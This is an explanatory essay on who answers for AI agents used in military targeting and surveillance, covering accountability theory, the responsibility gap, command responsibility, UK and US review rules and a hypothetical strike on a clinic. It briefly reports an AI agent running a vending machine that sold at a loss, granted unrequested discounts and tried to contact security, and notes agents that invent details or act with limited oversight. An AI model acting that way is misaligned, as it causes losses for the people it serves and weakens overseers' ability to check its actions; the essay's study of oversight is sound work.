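# Holding AI Agents Accountable in Surveillance and Military Use

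## What accountability means and which AI agents are in use

Armed forces, intelligence services and police use artificial intelligence to search records, recognise faces and vehicles, recommend targets and, in some weapons, carry out attacks. A growing share of this software consists of AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps, choose their own actions and use tools such as databases, sensors or other programs. Accountability concerns who must answer for what the software does, to whom, and with what consequences. States have long had commanders, courts, inspectors and legislatures to call soldiers and officials to account. It is much less certain that people can supervise systems that act faster than anyone can review them, or honestly answer for the results.

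### Accountability as a relation

In politics, "accountability" is used to mean almost any virtue in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University, likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum, or oversight body, can be a court, a commander, an inspector or a parliament, and the actor can be one official or a whole organisation.

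Suppose an air strike hits the wrong house. The unit has to report what it struck, on what intelligence and on whose order. An investigator can then question that account, perhaps asking why nobody looked at the house again that morning, and decide whether the error was reasonable, careless or criminal. The consequence might be a court martial, a reprimand or a rewritten procedure. If the unit cannot reconstruct what its software showed the analyst, the investigator has little to question, which holds up the judgement and any consequence.

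Scholars have argued over whether the last step, facing consequences, is necessary. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible but need not be imposed, and he counts informal ones such as a ruined reputation. He also accepts oversight bodies that cannot punish anyone. Ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings, but a parliament can take up those findings and put pressure on the minister.

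Accountability is separate from safety, since a targeting program might never misidentify anyone and still leave its operators answerable to nobody, and an army can hold a proper inquiry into a thoroughly unsafe weapon. Transparency is closer to accountability, and Bovens treats it as a prerequisite, but publishing data does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, similarly object that "explainable" AI can trace an output back to its source data and show which data carried the most weight, but that this gives no moral reason for the attack. They are right, though an investigator would still want the trace.

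Legal liability is the kind of accountability that courts enforce. Bovens considers it the least ambiguous kind because statutes and precedents set detailed standards, but he lists four other kinds of oversight body: elected representatives, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and the public with its interest groups. A minister who resigns over a failed operation has faced a consequence without any court ruling. Paying compensation meets a government's liability, but if the government refuses to explain itself, it has done little else to account for its actions.

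Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, rules and permissions direct conduct in advance but do not require anyone to explain their actions. Much of what governments do about military AI is control in this sense, including approval before deployment, contract conditions and limits on what software may do on its own. These measures contribute to accountability when someone has to answer for how they applied them.

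An AI agent fits poorly as the actor in an accountability relation. It can generate an explanation on request, but it holds no office and no court can try it. Cody Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that a person whom the army orders into a position becomes answerable but an agent does not, so the commander must own every authority and risk. Whether this is always fair to the commander is disputed. Some argue that when nobody could foresee or control a machine's behaviour, no person can fairly answer for the harm it causes, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

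### Four kinds of system

*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military AI, examines systems one by one instead of judging "AI" as a whole. That is sensible, since the systems in use differ a good deal in what they leave people to do.

Search and recognition tools find things in data, and their mistakes are wrong matches or missed objects. Defense Daily's *Palantir Touts Increasing Adoption Of Maven AI Detection System* describes one such tool, a computer-vision platform that searches imagery and video for potential targets and is now also used for disaster response and border security.

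A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, while a person formally decides. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), such systems could inform decisions including whom or what to attack, whom to detain, and for how long. Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark individuals as suspected militants, is one such system.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives on the radar transmitters it detects, is an old example. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Some cases are hard to classify as either. *Stop Saying “AI”* discusses "last mile" targeting, where software may steer the final part of an attack by a weapon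 that has only limited autonomy or has lost its link to the operator.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. Nichols describes them as a model wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, offers its staff a program for building them. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* invites all 3 million personnel to create assistants for multi-step tasks without writing code.

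One product can span several of these categories. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, grew out of an earlier effort called Project Maven. It still detects objects in drone video, but it also combines the results with satellite imagery, troop records and supply data in a single picture that commanders use to plan operations and choose targets. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a Marine Corps message describes the system as government-owned and contractor-operated, so at least two organisations are involved in producing its output.

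### From detection to damage assessment

Armies follow set procedures when they attack. Under US joint doctrine, set out in the manual *JP 3-60* (2018), commanders state their objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, and analysts work out which weapons would suit each target. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls this deliberate targeting when there is time to schedule the attack, and US Air Force planners normally look 72 to 96 hours ahead.

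Dynamic targeting is a faster sequence for targets that turn up too late to be scheduled. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* lists its steps, colloquially called the "kill chain", as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the formula to October 1996, when the Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted it would become possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth".

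Surveillance follows a roughly parallel sequence, from collecting data to acting against a person. No single doctrine defines its stages, so the match in the table is approximate.

| Step | In targeting | In surveillance | Work that software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | An agency collects images, messages or travel records | Detecting objects, searching for patterns |
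| Fix | Staff establish what and where it is | Analysts tie the data to a named person | Matching faces, combining sources |
| Track | Sensors keep it in view | The agency follows movements and contacts | Following an object or person across feeds |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and seek approval | An official weighs whether to act | Proposing targets or suspects, estimating damage, suggesting options |
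| Engage | A unit attacks | Officers stop, arrest or detain the person | Guiding or, in autonomous weapons, carrying out the attack |
| Assess | Staff judge what the attack did | A supervisor or court reviews the action, if anyone does | Comparing images from before and after |

The "target" row shows how far software has moved from finding things towards assessing them. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists several things these systems may do, including proposing targets, calculating expected collateral damage and suggesting a course of action. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that autonomous weapons operate only in the mission execution phase, whereas decision-support systems contribute across several phases, though the distinction can blur in practice. A debate about who fires the weapon therefore overlooks much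 of software's earlier role. By the time an officer approves a strike, software may have selected the proposed target, gathered the supporting evidence and estimated the number of civilians nearby.

Many people shared the work of targeting before AI arrived. The Air Force publication quotes Major General Margaret Woodward on Operation Odyssey Dawn, the 2011 air campaign over Libya, for which a targeting centre developed about three-quarters of both the targets and the collateral-damage estimates. The same publication makes commanders, planners and intelligence specialists in each unit responsible for ensuring that the information they receive is accurate, including coordinates and fuse settings. Software adds contributors to a process in which it was already hard to work out who was responsible for an error.

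### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in such a sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each consequential action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person monitoring it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it.

The phrases are useful as long as it is clear which step they describe. An officer who approves every strike is in the loop for the attack, but not when the software discards thousands of images beforehand. The phrases also don't specify how much the person can do in the time available. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting*, which summarises a longer legal report, mentions target approvals that reportedly took seconds. If this second-hand account is accurate, a human was formally in the loop each time. Project Ploughshares'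 *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* raises a similar doubt about being on the loop, questioning whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of autonomous drones and cannot intervene in real time.

### What agents change

AI agents are harder to examine than conventional AI systems, which give an output that a reviewer can check. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that take actions towards complex goals with limited human oversight, and it opens with a harmless example. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to contact the company's security team after learning that it was a computer program. The machine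 lost money, and because no single output explains the loss, a reviewer would have to examine Claude's actions over the whole month.

A military or police agent would create the same kind of problem, because it would leave a long record of searches, summaries and messages, most of them unremarkable on their own. Some of those steps also have effects before anyone reads about them. An agent that searches a surveillance database intrudes on someone's privacy when it runs the query, whatever its final report recommends. When an agent tasks a drone, that drone becomes unavailable for other uses.

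Agents can also direct other agents. When Anthropic repeated the vending experiment, it added a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, agents in the same arrangement lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby to find underpriced computer hardware, and he wants the Pentagon to organise its own agents similarly under human commanders. Each added layer puts another step between a person's instruction and the resulting act, so an investigator has to establish what instructions passed between agents as well as what the commander told the first one.

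An AI agent that is good at hard tasks can also be unreliable on easy ones. Nichols cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had completed. A supervisor who checks only the difficult steps could miss such failures.

### The scale of use in 2026

Most of the published figures come from the United States. According to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by late September. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems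 for analysing data. On 1 October the Marine Corps widened its Maven licence to allow accounts for authorised personnel at every level of the commands the licence covers.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal through which Defense Department personnel use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) announced its agent-building tool for unclassified work on 10 March. By mid-April, staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once (Breaking Defense, 2026). That averages about eleven sessions per agent, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, many of the others must have been used very little. By late June, the Pentagon's AI office reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents (CDAO,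 2026).

The user totals reported for GenAI.mil do not quite agree. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) quotes an official who said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the portal at least once, and that about 500,000 of them used it nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than that total, so at least one of the numbers is out of date or counts something else.

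Most of these 100,000 agents seem to do office work rather than choose targets. The department's examples are after-action reports, memos and financial analysis. But the official Harper quotes also said that the Pentagon will extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, which hold its intelligence. User counts don't show how many actions agents take on those networks without a person's approval, which an oversight body would need to know.

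### Why secrecy makes it harder

Accountability starts with information, and the people with the strongest reason to question surveillance and military software often lack the facts to do so. Someone flagged by an intelligence service's software usually does not know it, unlike someone refused a loan by a bank's software, who knows about the refusal and can complain. The family of someone killed in an air strike may never learn what software the planners used.

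Some of the secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learns what a recognition model tends to miss can hide from it. But the Pentagon also withholds facts of little obvious use to an enemy. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names two officials and no longer lists the others. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven program. Congressional committees may well know the name, but journalists and the public, two of the oversight bodies on Bovens's list, cannot question an official they cannot identify.

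That leaves most of the oversight to people with security clearance: commanders, inspectors general, and a few legislators and judges. They are fewer than their civilian counterparts, and they rely on the agency they are supposed to examine for much of their information.

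## Deciding which person answers for an agent's actions

When an AI agent contributes to a wrongful strike or arrest, a person or a government has to answer for it. Usually several people were involved, and each can blame another. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether it can be fair to blame any of them. Armed forces can't wait for them to agree, and some have begun writing down who is responsible for what.

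### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Manufacturers and operators normally answer for what a machine does because they can predict its behaviour and step in. Matthias argued that this no longer holds for machines that learn, since their behaviour depends on what they learn in use as well as on their original programming. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

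Robert Sparrow took similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
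2. People are fairly held responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
3. The makers and users of a sufficiently autonomous machine cannot foresee or control what it does.
4. The machine cannot be held responsible either.
5. So some deaths will have nobody responsible for them, and using such machines in war is unjust.

Sparrow argues that a person must be responsible for a killing in war because those who kill an enemy owe him at least that much respect. He thinks that blaming programmers who gave fair warning of the risks would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. An officer's orders explain less and less of the outcome as the machine decides more. Sparrow holds that the machine can't be punished either, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer and a machine can't suffer.

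The claim about unpredictability has some official support. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, states that an autonomous system's overall activity may be predictable although its individual actions may not be.

Sparrow was writing about future weapons that would choose targets without a person. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian Defence Department publication, extends the worry to decision-support systems. In his example, software wrongly identifies a structure as a military installation, and an operator who is short of time and trusts the high confidence score authorises a strike. Carroll asks whether the fault lies with the operator, the developers, the commander who approved the system, or nobody. Because the operator made the final decision, the answer depends heavily on what the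 operator could have known.

### Three replies to the argument

Many military lawyers say that the commander answers for the decision to deploy. Michael Schmitt argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a human still decides to send the weapon out, and that a commander who knows it cannot tell soldiers from civilians is responsible for what follows. On this view, a commander can be responsible without foreseeing the particular harm. For example, an officer who lets an untrained artillery crew fire near a village is responsible for the shell that hits a house, even though he could not have predicted which shell it would be.

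JSP 936 takes much the same position. The ministry concedes that it can be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, but says that testing can establish the overall level of risk. Suppose tests show that an agent wrongly identifies 2 buildings in every 100. A commander who strikes 500 buildings it proposes without further checks should expect about ten mistakes, and can hardly call them unforeseeable. But the 2 per cent rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. An agent that chooses its own steps may soon face different conditions, and a supplier may have withheld bad results. Some of the commander's responsibility then shifts to whoever produced the figure or hid the bad results.

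In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke proposed sharing the responsibility among developers, who limit what a machine can do, commanders, who limit where it operates, and operators, who set its task. None of them controls the outcome completely, but Schulzke argues that people can be responsible without complete control. He is surely right, though sharing responsibility creates a practical difficulty that political scientists call the "problem of many hands." Ten people's small mistakes may together kill a family, even though each mistake deserves a reprimand at most.

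In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that someone of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That person would be responsible even if nobody could predict or control it. Similarly, civil law already makes companies pay for damage from some dangerous activities without proof of carelessness.

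How well this works depends on the consequence for the person held responsible. It seems fair to require a general who volunteered for the role to explain a disaster or resign over it. Imprisoning her for something she could not have prevented is much harder to defend. A captain who accepted the role because his colonel told him to has not freely agreed to it. These replies therefore leave a narrower gap than Sparrow's argument suggests. It consists mostly of cases where everyone took reasonable care, the machine failed in a way no test would have revealed, and people still want somebody to be guilty.

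### Command responsibility

International criminal law already has a doctrine for holding superiors responsible for what others do. Under the statute of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, prosecutors had to prove three things besides the crime itself:

- The accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime, with effective control over that person.
- The accused knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had done so.
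- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, has a slightly different version. A military commander is liable if he "should have known" about the crimes and they resulted from his failure to exercise proper control. He is not liable for failing to take measures outside his power. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what he could do from another country.

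Command responsibility is hard to apply when the subordinate is a machine. The doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A program that mistakes a clinic for a barracks has neither in any sense a court recognises, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The duty to punish also makes little sense for a program. A commander can withdraw it or have it retrained, but that is closer to repairing a rifle than to disciplining a soldier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which excludes software.

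Only the knowledge element is fairly easy to apply to agents. Test reports and earlier errors can give a commander reason to know that an agent is unreliable, much as complaints from villagers can give him reason to know that a platoon is looting.

Prosecutors have two other routes. They can treat the agent as a weapon and charge the commander directly, as they would if he had ordered an artillery barrage on a market. But they would normally have to show that he meant to hit civilians or knew that he would, and whether recklessness is enough varies between crimes and courts. They can also base the case on what his human subordinates did. If targeting officers knowingly approve unlawful strikes that an agent proposed, and their superior finds out and does nothing, ordinary command responsibility applies.

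An honest mistake by a human analyst often isn't a war crime either. But agents make it possible for one faulty component to cause many such mistakes, with no individual guilty of a crime.

### The state's own responsibility

A state can be responsible under international law even when none of its officials has committed a crime. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as the state's own, even when soldiers disobey orders. A contractor's conduct also counts if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its control. The responsible state must stop the violation and make full reparation, which can include compensation.

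Attribution is easy when an army sent out the weapon. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, mention a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Ukraine could argue that Russia is responsible without identifying the programmer or the launch crew.

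A claim against the state would still need to show a breach, and not every civilian death is one. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so a state that did so and was still wrong may not have broken any rule. Claims are also hard to enforce, because international courts generally need the state's consent and domestic courts often refuse to hear claims over combat abroad. Even a successful claim does not settle which person inside the government should have acted differently.

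### The moral crumple zone

When institutions do pick a person, they may pick the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

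One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame, although others had designed the panel. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The crew handled the aircraft badly, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice flying without it.

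Elish's idea is easy to stretch too far, because an operator who carries more than their share of the blame can still be at fault. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault. They also found that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly.

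Military targeting could produce the same result. The operator's approval comes last and is recorded with a name and a time, whereas the decisions that shaped the software are spread over years, offices and contracts. A rule that a human must approve every strike can make this worse if that person cannot check what they are approving.

### Who is named in practice

The UK's assignment of responsibility is the most detailed of the published ones discussed here. In its directive JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence states that operators are not solely responsible for how AI systems behave. Those who govern a system must identify a person responsible for each factor that contributes to its results, such as the correctness of machine-learning data. For every agreed use, someone must also set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The ministry requires both to be checked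 again if the use changes.

Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO, to make sure suitable checks are in place across its AI projects. When a system moves from its developers to the forces that will use it, the outgoing RAISO must make sure the receiving organisation has proper accountability arrangements, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The directive leaves most other roles to each organisation because, the ministry says, AI projects vary so much.

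By October 2025, 17 organisations had RAISOs, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of these officers' own statements, says that they are not responsible for technical delivery, assurance of individual systems or operational deployment. After a bad strike, a RAISO might therefore have to explain why nobody had been named to check the data, but would not answer for the strike itself. The ministry calls its progress "formative". According to its cover note, JSP 936 is partly an ideal that organisations cannot yet meet.

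JSP 936 excludes common office tools when the risk from their output is low, and leaves users to check the results. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports a freedom-of-information reply showing that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This is reasonable for a meeting note, but less so if the note later becomes evidence in a decision about force, when its readers may not know that a model wrote it.

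Australia's debate is about what happens after an AI system recommends a target. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. But an article published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, argues that no published doctrine yet specifies what standard a commander should apply when a target comes from AI. In its hypothetical example, an officer receives a recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94 and has ninety seconds to decide. He has to ask his legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own.

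The article suggests that units draft their own procedures in the meantime. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. Another requires a second officer's approval above a set level of risk. In a third, the legal officer asks whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. The third is the most useful because it could stop a bad strike. Reading out the data's origin could do the reverse of what the article intends, by making the commander a crumple zone who is on record as having acknowledged something he had no way to check.

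The paper also bases its scheme on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out commanders' duties. Those articles deal with breaches by people under a commander's control, so they give stronger support to a duty to supervise the staff who use an agent than to liability for the agent's own errors.

In the United States, NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to duties on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not expressly mention the use of force. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots under a four-star officer, as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. It would both buy equipment and use it. Each of the armed services will add a component command, according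 to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The memo's two signatories wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. An officer who both bought and fielded a faulty drone would have fewer people to blame for it. But she would also be judging her own purchases, and the announced plans do not settle whether she or a regional commander who borrowed the drones would answer for a wrongful attack.

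### An outdated entry in a target file

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would divide responsibility. A militia ran a radio workshop in a building, then left, and a clinic moved in. An army's intelligence database still lists the building as a militia site, and nobody has checked the entry for 26 months.

An agent prepares files on the militia's communications. It retrieves the entry, combines it with last week's drone image of a van and a rooftop antenna, and writes a one-page summary marked "high confidence". The summary omits the date of the last check because it has no space for it. An operator with delegated authority has four minutes to review the file. He approves it, and the strike kills patients.

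| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | A third of the entries were more than a year old; nobody had mentioned that an agent read them | Marked old entries as unverified, or removed them |
| Developer | The summary left out dates | Added the date, or made the agent stop when it met an old entry |
| Certifier | The tests had used only current records | Tested old records, or barred the agent from urgent strikes |
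| Commander | The tests had used only current records, and his own order had cut review to four minutes | Required a second, recent source, or allowed more time |
| Operator | The summary and its confidence rating, but not the age of the entry | Asked for the date, or refused to approve |

An old entry leading to a wrong target is a foreseeable kind of error, even though nobody could have predicted that the agent would pick this clinic. Four of the five people knew something that made such an error more likely. Cole and Wilkinson report a similar allegation, that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data. Matthias's idea of an unpredictable machine explains little here, because the army had the relevant knowledge but held it in separate offices.

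The commander seems to bear the most responsibility, since he alone knew both the limits of the tests and how little time the operator had. The developer comes next, for leaving out a date that any analyst would want to see. The operator, whose name is on the approval, could have asked for the date, but he had the least information and time. A criminal conviction looks unlikely for any of them, because nobody knew that the building was a clinic and no subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent. The state would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify the target, so it would probably owe compensation.

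Under the British rules, someone should have been responsible for the quality of that database. But the data owner might work in a different organisation from the team that built the agent. Naming her would have achieved little unless somebody told her that an agent was using her records to prepare strikes.

Who is responsible depends on the facts. If the entry was current and the agent invented a detail that made the building look military, the data owner is not responsible, but the developer and certifier still are, because language models are well known for making things up. The agent might instead misread the building in a way that no reasonable test would have caught, even though the records were current, two independent sources agreed and the operator had a full day. It is then hard to say that any of the five did wrong, but the army would still owe the families an explanation.

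## Review and approval before a system is fielded

In the clinic example, the army used an agent whose tests had covered only current records. Armed forces have approval procedures that should catch such omissions before anyone uses a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) sets out the best-known procedure, which requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice. The directive probably wouldn't have covered the clinic agent, because it prepared files and didn't fire weapons.

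### The procedure in Directive 3000.09

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design through to use. All of them must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and all of them need realistic testing and a legal review. Only some also need approval from the top of the department, mainly autonomous weapons for attack as opposed to those that defend a base or a ship. For these, the procedure runs as follows:

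1. The armed service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior review. It can ask a working group of officials from across the department for advice.
2. Before formal development, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. The service develops and tests it.
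4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
5. Once the weapon is in use, the service monitors it, tests any changes, and seeks new approvals if a change is large enough.

Fielding means any operational use, so a prototype sent to a war zone counts.

At the first approval, officials mostly have a design and some plans to review. They must verify that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will break off the attack or request the operator's input. The design must also account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, officials need test results from realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions against the weapon, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if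 it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need proper training and an interface that makes clear what the system is doing and how to switch it off.

The directive sets no fixed threshold for approval. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and specifies that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Two groups of officials could therefore see the same result, such as one wrong target in 200, and reach opposite decisions without either violating the policy. Holding them accountable would require knowing their reasons, but the public can't see even the list of weapons. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular system.

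### Exemptions, exclusions and waivers

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people;
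- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions make sense for missiles, which carry no people and which a ship may have only seconds to shoot down. But "equipment" can have people in it. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which operators supervise, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the department's acquisition rules are supposed to make programs document why an exemption applies.

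Other systems fall outside the directive, including mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system. An AI agent that breaks into an air-defence network and shuts it down therefore needs no approval under Directive 3000.09, however autonomously it acts, though other rules may apply.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review for "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or set an expiry date for waivers. As the directive is worded, a waiver removes only the senior review. The weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality, but no under secretary has to check that this was done. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the department must now tell Congress about any waiver.

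### No general "human in the loop" rule

Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though it is often mistaken for such a ban. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it prohibits no particular weapon. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 policy. The written provisions of the 2023 version don't use it either.

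The policy requires judgement, which the Congressional Research Service explains can mean a decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular valley for an hour, knowing what it attacks and what else is there, may have exercised enough judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability concerns.

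In June 2026, a Defense Department official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is wrong as a description of the directive's text. It may be right about practice, since Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the US military has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. But the department could abandon that practice without amending the directive.

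### Legal review under Article 36

International law also requires states to review new weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. Under the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC recommends that states begin the review as early as possible and always finish it before using the weapon. It also says that the reviewers' decision must take effect, whether they approve the weapon, stop it or restrict its use.

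The United States has not joined the protocol, and its Defense Department denies that customary law imposes the same duty. The department has still reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, as Michael Meier explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025). Its lawyers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider what restrictions or training it needs.

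These questions are easier to answer for a bullet than for a recognition model. A bullet that expands in the body does so in every country, but a model that separates tanks from tractors in the desert may do badly in farmland at harvest time, so it's hard to call any of its effects inherent. The lawyer has to approve it for stated places and targets, which requires test data from those places and a model that stays the same after approval.

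### What should trigger a new review

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe a hypothetical scenario from a 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on his tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. Engineers can retrain the weapon, perhaps in hours. Under Army policy, soldiers invalidate a weapon's legal approval if they substantially change its intended use or expected effects. The retrained weapon is still intended to attack tanks, but it may now also react to a farm trailer loaded with tyres.

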